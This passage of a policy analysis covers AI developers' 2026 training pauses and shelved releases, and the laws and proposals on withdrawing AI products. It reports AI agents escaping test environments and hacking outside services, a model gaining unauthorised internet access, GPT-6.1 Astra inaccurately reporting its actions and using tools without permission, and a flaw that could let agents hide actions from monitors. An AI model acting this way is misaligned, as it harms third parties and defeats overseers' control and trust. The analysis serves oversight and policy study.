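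Anthropic's reason was that stopping would not lower the risk if its rivals continued. The earlier example of a faulty product somewhat supports this argument, since withdrawing the product did more harm than good when three-quarters of the risk continued at a rival. A developer that falls behind may also lose its influence over the rest of the industry.

Critics can answer that a pledge with this exception lapses when companies are most tempted to cut corners, because competition is fiercest when nobody has a large lead. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which could allow standards to weaken across the industry while each company truthfully said it was no worse than the others.

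As in the earlier example, the argument depends on whether rivals share the danger. It may be a good reason to continue training, but a poor reason to keep selling a product whose fault no rival shares.

### What companies held back

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all held back some training, testing or releases in 2026.

| Company and date | Trigger | What the company held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
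| OpenAI, July and August | A hack by its own agents, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Some training of models intended for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest training run |
| Anthropic, by August | Its disclosure that its models had broken into outside organisations came first | External cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | A new Muse model | Unclear |
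| OpenAI, September | A research model gained access to the internet | Training, evaluation and some internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Poor results in tests of honesty and obedience to limits | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company released a successor in November |

Less is public about the steps Anthropic and Meta took. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training. Its prospectus later revealed that there had also been a security-related training delay.

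Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the Muse delay in September while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He had a reason to publicize the delay, since it supported his case that companies could decide for themselves when to wait.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first stopped models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

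OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the hack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level even while a model is still in development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed work on Astra to meet this requirement.

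This is the best evidence that a framework changed what a company did in 2026. But the hack had already given OpenAI a strong reason to improve its security, so it might have slowed down without the framework. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still intended to release Astra eventually. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the launch on 3 September, 27 days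 after the company said it was slowing down.

OpenAI had some evidence for its judgement. In one set of tests, it gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

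However, OpenAI had set the threshold, run these tests and decided whether the results were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was also changing the policy it was applying. A rewrite could make the framework stricter, and OpenAI said it wanted to cover more of the training process. But outsiders will find it harder to hold a company to a promise that it revises during the first serious test.

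### What the pause cost

OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no total. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts who estimated that investigating the hack had used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. Even the higher figure is less than seven hours' revenue at the $20 billion annual rate OpenAI had reached in December 2025. The estimate excludes the lost training time, which may have been far more expensive.

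OpenAI also accepted an expense that will continue long after the two-week pause and grow as the company trains larger models. It now requires other AI systems to monitor its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

As part of this monitoring, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule is much more precise than a promise to act "as appropriate," and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

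A narrower safeguard applies when customers use Astra. If OpenAI's monitors detect possible unauthorised behaviour, they stop the model's current task, but the model stays on sale. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, while a task sent through the API simply stops.

OpenAI continued its longer-term expansion during the slowdown. *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter it published in August, also announced that the company had joined a data-centre project in Ohio with a planned capacity of about 8 gigawatts. Pausing a training run is consistent with building computers for later ones, but the investment suggests that OpenAI expected the delay to be temporary.

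### Eleven days in September

The second pause became public on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. In one case, agents found public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." OpenAI also expected to have to pause again.

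OpenAI later said that the halt followed a different incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them internally with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

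OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of agents try to escape from restricted environments. Some got out, moved between systems and reached the internet through flaws the company had not known about. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before resuming. The pause therefore improved security as well as the company's image.

Outsiders had less chance to judge whether 11 days were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness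 that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI was going to replace its most capable product with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it said it would not release the model as planned. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra reported its actions to users less accurately than its predecessor did. It also carried on with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes by using outside tools and services. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

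The same training had made the model more useful in some ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness," OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. A model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also be more likely to get past a user's limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

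Giving up a planned launch of its flagship cost OpenAI more than an ordinary research delay would have. But the company also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses do not want an agent that uses services without permission and then gives a false account of its work, and most of the resulting problems would have affected OpenAI's own customers.

OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to change the training that followed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. OpenAI's customers therefore got an improved flagship about two to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October the company would have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

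InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both the replacement model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity. Astra was also the company's first public model to receive a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters. Under its framework, a high rating calls for stronger safeguards, so OpenAI can release even a model with the top rating if it considers the safeguards sufficient.

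### Products stayed on sale

None of these steps took a deployed product away from customers. During the first pause, OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products, according to Forlini. During the second, it launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated*, Gangwar (2026) reports that they were released the week before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

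Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference. This was on 29 September, the day after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and training of its most capable models was still on hold. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work, and its similar version number does not prove that it had the same faults as Astra. Releasing Sol was consistent with OpenAI's position that Astra had failed specific tests, but it also gave the company a new product to sell at its main event for developers.

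Whether to pause GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder question, because it was already in use. In OpenAI's tests without production safeguards, it tried to attack surrounding systems more than half the time. OpenAI kept it on sale and argued that the safeguards on its deployed products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That defence is reasonable, since the model was instructed in the tests to develop ways of exploiting security flaws, which few customers would ask for. But the claim relies on tests that OpenAI ran itself after the incident, and customers had to trust that the safeguards would work.

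### Real costs or cheap stops

OpenAI is the strongest example of a company accepting commercial losses for safety. It delayed its largest training run, took on a lasting increase in computing costs and cancelled the launch of a flagship model, all while competitors could use the time to catch up. The victims of the July hack were also outsiders, and the earlier analysis suggested that companies have the least financial reason to protect people who are not their customers. But OpenAI could not easily ignore this harm, because Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and could trace the damage.

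OpenAI may have acted mainly out of concern for safety, but outside pressure also gave it reasons to look careful. Lawmakers were demanding stronger safeguards, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to prevent OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 Astra decision the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump. It was also a private company that had just postponed its share sale, so it did not have to worry about an immediate fall in a public share price.

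Sceptics can point out that companies stopped where it cost them least. Pausing a new model can cost less than withdrawing one already in use. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a month from its current model and expects a new one to raise that to $1.1 billion. Delaying the new model for a month costs $100 million in revenue. Switching off the current model for a month could cost $1 billion if customers have nothing else to use.

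The difference in cost between withdrawing a model and delaying its release is smaller if the company has an older model as a fallback. Suppose it releases the new model, finds a fault and moves everyone back to the old one for a month. It loses about $100 million in revenue, as it would have by delaying the release. The extra cost comes from broken software, angry customers and damage to the company's reputation for reliability. The pauses of 2026 involved unreleased models, which no customers had built their work around, so they could not show whether a company would accept that extra cost.

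A third explanation is that companies stopped training because the danger was in training. OpenAI's agents had escaped from research and test environments, where they had powerful abilities and fewer safeguards than deployed products. Switching off ChatGPT would not have fixed those environments. Stopping training cost OpenAI less money than switching off ChatGPT would have, but it was also the more sensible response, so the choice does not show that OpenAI was protecting revenue.

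The three explanations lead to different predictions about what a company would do if a fault defeated the safeguards on a profitable product already in use. A company that puts safety first would withdraw the product even if its customers objected, while one that pauses only when it has little to lose would look for a patch. The closest case in 2026 was Fable 5, but the evidence that its safeguards had failed was disputed, and Anthropic had only a few hours to consider it.

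## Laws that let governments order a withdrawal

In the pauses of 2026, the companies that stood to lose money also decided when to stop and restart. Legislators could give that decision to a regulator or a court, but few have done so for AI. The European Union (EU) has the most explicit powers. US states mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, so an American official who wants a product off the market must rely on laws written for other purposes, as the commerce secretary did with Fable 5.

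### Europe's power over models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes between general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, which can do many tasks, and the systems that companies build on them, such as ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the models through its AI Office.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act says the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate." Under the Act, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall can also disable the product for customers who already have it. The developer of a hosted model could do both by refusing customers' requests.

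The test for a withdrawal is loose. The Commission can ask for safeguards against a large-scale risk only if it has evaluated the model and has a "serious and substantiated concern," but the article does not attach that condition to a withdrawal. Judges would probably still want similar evidence before accepting that a withdrawal was necessary. The article also sets no deadline. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue," in which the developer of a high-risk model can offer its own safeguards. The Commission can then make those safeguards binding and close the case, which gives a company a formal opportunity to argue for patching a model instead of withdrawing it.

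A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine and, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, can review any decision the Commission takes under the Act.

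For a large company, 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' worldwide revenue, and less if its sales are growing quickly. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine would equal about 55 days of its EU sales. A developer that cared only about revenue might prefer to pay the fine if it expected to be off the EU market for longer than that. But it could not be sure of paying only once, because Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments without setting a rate for them.

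These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have used them to remove a model. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request documents and information from a model's developer, and it can fine developers whose responses are misleading. It could therefore see some of the internal records that outsiders lack, which may help reveal why companies delay withdrawing models.

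The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers withdrawal in more detail. It is voluntary, but signing it helps a developer show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer may keep offering a model only if it judges the model's large-scale risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary." The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code has the same weakness as the safety frameworks.

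The code is more precise about reporting. A developer must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within ten days if the model may have caused a death. These reports could alert the regulator to a fault before the developer has decided what to do about it.

### Europe's power over products

Other parts of the Act apply to the finished systems that people use. The dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, which includes the July 2026 amendments.

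| Provision | Who acts | When they can or must act | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 79 | A national authority | An evaluation finds that a risky system breaks the Act | The company has at most 15 working days to correct or remove it | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 20 | The provider of a high-risk system | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act | Immediately | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |
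| Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system in use | They see a need to intervene | None, since they must be able to stop it during use | The same dates as Article 20 |

Fines for breaking these rules can generally reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or 7% for practices that the Act bans outright.

The European Commission's *Article 79* lets a national authority restrict or remove a system in its own country if the company does not comply in time. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, or 30 days for banned practices, the measure counts as justified. The authority can remove the system before those periods end, but it must complete its evaluation first, and the article sets no deadline for that.

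Article 79 also depends on a breach of the Act, which limits authorities at present. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists grounds including banned practices, failures to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and breaches of transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an authority could find a product dangerous and still have no breach on which to base an order.

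The amendments changed which regulator would oversee the best-known products. According to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT is an example of the first kind. The AI Office has the same powers over these systems as a national authority, including the power to order a withdrawal or recall. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates these powers to 2 August 2026. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the office may take up to four months to say whether it will.

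The amendments also added a ban that would have covered the Grok images. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, from 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps built for that purpose and any other system that foreseeably produces such images because it lacks reasonable safeguards. A company in xAI's position could no longer answer complaints by limiting the feature to paying customers. It would have to block the images or risk an order to remove the system.

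The European Commission's *Article 20* is the only one of these rules under which a company may have to withdraw a product without waiting for an official to ask. The duty begins when a provider considers, "or has reason to consider," that its system breaks the Act, so a manager could not avoid it by declining to look at the evidence. The provider can correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system "as appropriate," so a patch may be enough.

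The duty covers only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. A general chatbot would not usually count as high-risk, even one accused of reinforcing delusions. Orrick notes that high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

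The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state." Staff at a bank could use it to stop a faulty lending tool, but other banks could keep using the same tool. The article therefore helps each customer stop its own system, but doesn't ensure that the developer can withdraw the product from everyone. It may still make a withdrawal safer, because a customer that has planned how to stop a system is better prepared to lose it.

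### California's shutdown clause

The best-known attempt to require a shutdown option in the United States was California's Senate Bill (SB) 1047. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model.

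The bill did not set out when developers had to shut a model down, and it gave no official a specific power to order a shutdown. California's attorney general could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction. For violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

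Opponents were most concerned about models with published weights. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared its developer might have to shut it down. Legislators had partly answered this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. That change protected people who had downloaded a model, but it also let a developer comply after releasing weights it could never recall.

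Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, so it covered large models used for simple tasks but not smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He did not object specifically to the shutdown clause. Developers of hosted models could already refuse requests, so the clause would have added little to what they could technically do. It might have been more useful in making them decide in advance what would justify a shutdown, although they would have set those conditions themselves.

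### What the later state laws require

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law gives no official the power to withdraw a model, but it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A large developer that promised in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions, and then kept it on sale when those conditions were met, could therefore be breaking the law.

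The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company may also avoid any clear breach if its framework is vague about withdrawal. SaferAI found that most frameworks were vague about major steps.

New York came closer to regulating the decision itself in June 2025, when legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published frameworks and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

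Such reports could help regulators and courts establish when a company learned of a fault, which is often unclear in the cases described earlier. However, neither law lets a regulator order a company to switch off a model, even after receiving an alarming report, so the regulator would need to find that power in another law.

### Orders under privacy and consumer law

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost at once. It restored the service about four weeks later, after explaining its use of data more clearly, giving people a way to object and adding an age check.

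The authority acted before completing its investigation. European privacy law allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for disobeying. The case shows that a regulator can quickly remove a popular chatbot from one country. But it concerned personal data and children's access, and privacy law would be harder to use against a model that helped hackers without mishandling anyone's data.

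The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos, but it had already shut down the app, so the order took no product away from customers.

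A later case dealt more directly with harm from an AI product. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, more often in some communities than others. In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and agreed to delete the models it had built from customers' images. The company had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the order only prevented it from resuming.

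Both companies settled. A company that refuses to settle can contest the case before an administrative judge, then appeal to the commissioners and a federal court, which may take years. Once an order is final, each violation can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000, and each day of noncompliance can count as a separate violation.

The FTC has not used deletion against a leading language model. Unlike withdrawal, deletion is permanent. It also depends on how the company obtained the data, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. The FTC could order the deletion of a harmless model trained on unlawfully collected photographs, but not of a dangerous one trained on lawful data. A court might also consider it excessive to destroy a large model if only a tiny part of its data were unlawful.

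### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida has tried to use consumer law to restrict OpenAI before a trial. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had concealed ChatGPT's risks. A federal judge returned the case to Florida's courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction.

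WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's requests. OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. It would also have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, claiming that the product is safe, and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) adds that he wanted to prevent ChatGPT from using first-person language.

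Only the request about minors would take a deployed product away from anyone, but it could also affect adults. According to the motion, the free version of ChatGPT does not verify age, so OpenAI might have to check every user in Florida or block some of them. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Fable 5, when an order about foreigners also cut off Americans.

A court normally grants a temporary injunction only if waiting for the trial would cause harm that money could not repair. According to WPTV, Uthmeier argues that Florida's consumer law exempts the state from this test, and that he therefore only has to show he is likely to win. Even under that easier test, he would have to persuade a judge that a law against deceptive and unfair trade can control how a California-based company develops models it has not yet sold.

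OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests no order was blocking its work then. Other states have since sued OpenAI. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general each filed a case on 14 October, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. If those cases succeed, courts could order changes to the product, but probably not for several years.

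### What car recalls have that AI law lacks

US car law gives a regulator much broader powers. A manufacturer must recall a car that breaks a federal safety standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The second condition applies even if the regulator did not foresee the fault and has no rule against it. The manufacturer must inform the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of deciding that such a defect exists.

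NHTSA can decide for itself whether a vehicle has a defect. It collects complaints from drivers, and large manufacturers must regularly send it figures on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. Its investigators can demand records and test cars. If they find a defect, the agency can order a recall after giving the manufacturer a chance to respond, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in court. Most recalls happen without an order, because manufacturers know that the agency could issue one.

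AI regulators have only parts of this system. The EU can order withdrawals and requires some reporting, but most general chatbots have no agreed standard for telling a defect from ordinary bad behaviour. California and New York require reports but give no one the power to order a recall. The FTC and Florida's attorney general can go to court, but neither regularly receives the figures that would help it detect a new fault.

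Recall law already covers some AI products. After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports. The regulator could act because a car that drags a person has plainly failed, and because federal rules required the company to report such crashes.

Even a complete recall system can fail. Some General Motors engineers knew of trouble with an ignition switch for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars in 2014. The switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and GM's compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths. NHTSA staff had twice considered a formal investigation and decided against it. The agency fined GM $35 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting the defect late. A similar law for AI would need capable investigators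 and larger penalties, as well as a duty to report.

### Political abuse and dependent users

Officials could use a power of withdrawal to help a company's competitors or to punish a company they dislike, and the Fable 5 order raised that suspicion. CBS News' *Judge declines to immediately halt Hope Florida ads* reports that Uthmeier was campaigning for election in Florida while his motion was pending. That does not make his case weak, but an attorney general who wants votes may gain more from confronting an unpopular company than from quietly negotiating a repair. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes a Trump administration that favours light regulation of AI companies. Such a government might instead leave a dangerous product on the market.

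The Fable 5 case also weakens this objection, because the government had the model withdrawn without an AI recall law or published evidence. A dedicated law could require a written finding, a chance for the company to respond and quick court review. These conditions would make abuse harder but would not prevent it entirely, and officials might use the power more often if it had a secure legal basis.

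Each of these safeguards also takes time. The earlier calculations showed that it can be better for society to switch a product off before investigating, but the EU's procedure generally requires an evaluation first. US drug law can avoid this delay by letting the health secretary suspend a drug that poses an imminent hazard and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1977 the secretary used this power to suspend phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

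That case is also relevant to the objection that an order could hurt people who depend on a product, because the secretary gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments. SB 1047 would similarly have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The best evidence on what users lose when an AI product is withdrawn comes from Italy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet blocks also rose, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, so, like the Fable 5 withdrawal, it is weak evidence of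 how a withdrawal affects people who have long depended on a product.

Harm can continue during a transition period while users find a substitute, as with GPT-4o's notice period. Such a period therefore makes most sense for a product like phenformin, where a sudden stop could endanger patients who rely on it. If attackers were using a model to shut down power grids, 90 days would be far too long. A regulator would have to cut off most users immediately and make exceptions for those, such as hospitals, that could not safely stop.

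## Proposals to make withdrawal cheaper and more likely

Even a regulator with strong powers would usually learn of a fault after the company did, so the company would still be the first to decide whether to withdraw the product. Several proposals aim to make withdrawal more likely without an order from a regulator. In the earlier invented example, a company kept selling a faulty product because withdrawing it would have cost $500 million and saved only $80 million. A proposal can reduce the cost of withdrawal, increase the savings, or give the decision to someone who does not bear the loss.

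### Preparing customers for a shutdown

Withdrawing a product costs less if customers have something else to use. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and customers agree on fallbacks in advance, especially where an interruption could hurt people. The fallback might be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that organisations should retain human expertise and test switching to the fallback. For example, an insurer that wants to be able to handle claims by hand has to keep some people who know how.

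Customers can also build their systems so that one model can replace another. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends converting every model's output into a common format and planning a reduced service for when no model is available. It also advises armed forces to keep their most important rules out of the supplier's prompts and filters. Similarly, an insurer could use its own software to require a person to approve large claims, so that the rule would survive a change of model.

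Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have tested exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. The Fable 5 withdrawal is only weak evidence that fallbacks help, because although no widespread disruption came to light, customers had barely adopted the model. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that relying on a fallback can be riskier than limiting the use of AI from the start, and give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as an example.

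*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes a stricter design rule that forbids dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency appears, the developer must restore the ability to shut the system down before it continues any work that affects safety. If harm has already occurred, the developer must cut the system off by other means, such as isolating its network, and redesign it before using it again.

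The rule was written for AI agents inside a developer's own company, where the developer can inspect what depends on them. It would be harder to apply to products the developer sells, because the developer cannot see whether a hospital can still work without its model. The developer could require critical customers to prove they have tested a fallback. But almost every useful product creates some dependence, so a workable rule would have to specify how long an interruption each customer must be able to survive.

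*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. An agent may use one company's model, another's software and a third's servers, so stopping it at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained when a system could restart.

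O'Brien and colleagues also recommend training staff for likely and severe incidents, including behaviour nobody has seen before. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. The panel ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness, but did not place them among the ten most important priorities. These rankings are opinions, and some of the paper's contributors disclosed that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

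A rehearsal can itself disrupt customers. A developer could limit this by moving a few volunteers to the fallback for an hour, but the rehearsal would not reproduce the angry complaints and uncertain evidence of a real withdrawal.

### Contracts and priority customers

A contract can prevent a withdrawal from leading to a legal dispute. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers reserve the right to restrict or withdraw a model and exclude safety emergencies from any promise of minimum uptime. Developers should also settle refund terms in advance, so that managers know what a withdrawal will cost. For instance, individual subscribers might receive credit and businesses might receive compensation for their losses.

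Developers have partly adopted this idea. OpenAI's retirement policy, for example, allows shorter notice when safety requires it. But a contract that excuses the developer from paying moves the loss to customers without reducing it. O'Brien and colleagues also note that customers may not build the backup systems that their contracts require.

Developers could keep a priority list of customers who need more time or continued access, such as emergency services. The government used a similar list when it let more than 100 organisations return to Mythos 5 before the general controls ended. A list reduces harm to people who depend on a product, but it leaves priority customers using a faulty model where mistakes may matter most. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical incidents, a developer cuts off everyone except essential customers, and the model continues to give those customers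 irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests.

Electricity companies have long kept such lists, and omissions from them can cause harm. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, grid operators ordered power cuts to prevent a wider collapse. Many natural gas facilities had not registered as critical, so some lost power and could no longer supply gas to power stations. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it protected a hospital but cut off the company that ran the hospital's software.

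Suppose the company in the invented example moves its customers to an older model during the two months of repairs. It keeps three-quarters of its usual margin, so it loses $50 million instead of $200 million. Most customers stay, so the later loss falls from $300 million to $50 million. The total cost of withdrawal falls to $100 million, a fifth of the original. This is still more than the $80 million of harm the company would pay for, so it keeps selling the product.

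### Making companies pay for more of the harm

Lawmakers can make companies pay for more of the harm their products cause by making it easier for victims to win compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Victims must show that the software was defective and caused their injury, but not that the company was careless. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

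Liability can also discourage withdrawal. Under the directive, a court may consider a recall in deciding whether a product was defective, although the recall alone does not create a presumption that it was. US federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of an earlier defect. A clear rule that plaintiffs generally cannot use the withdrawal of an AI product as proof that it was defective would remove one reason to delay.

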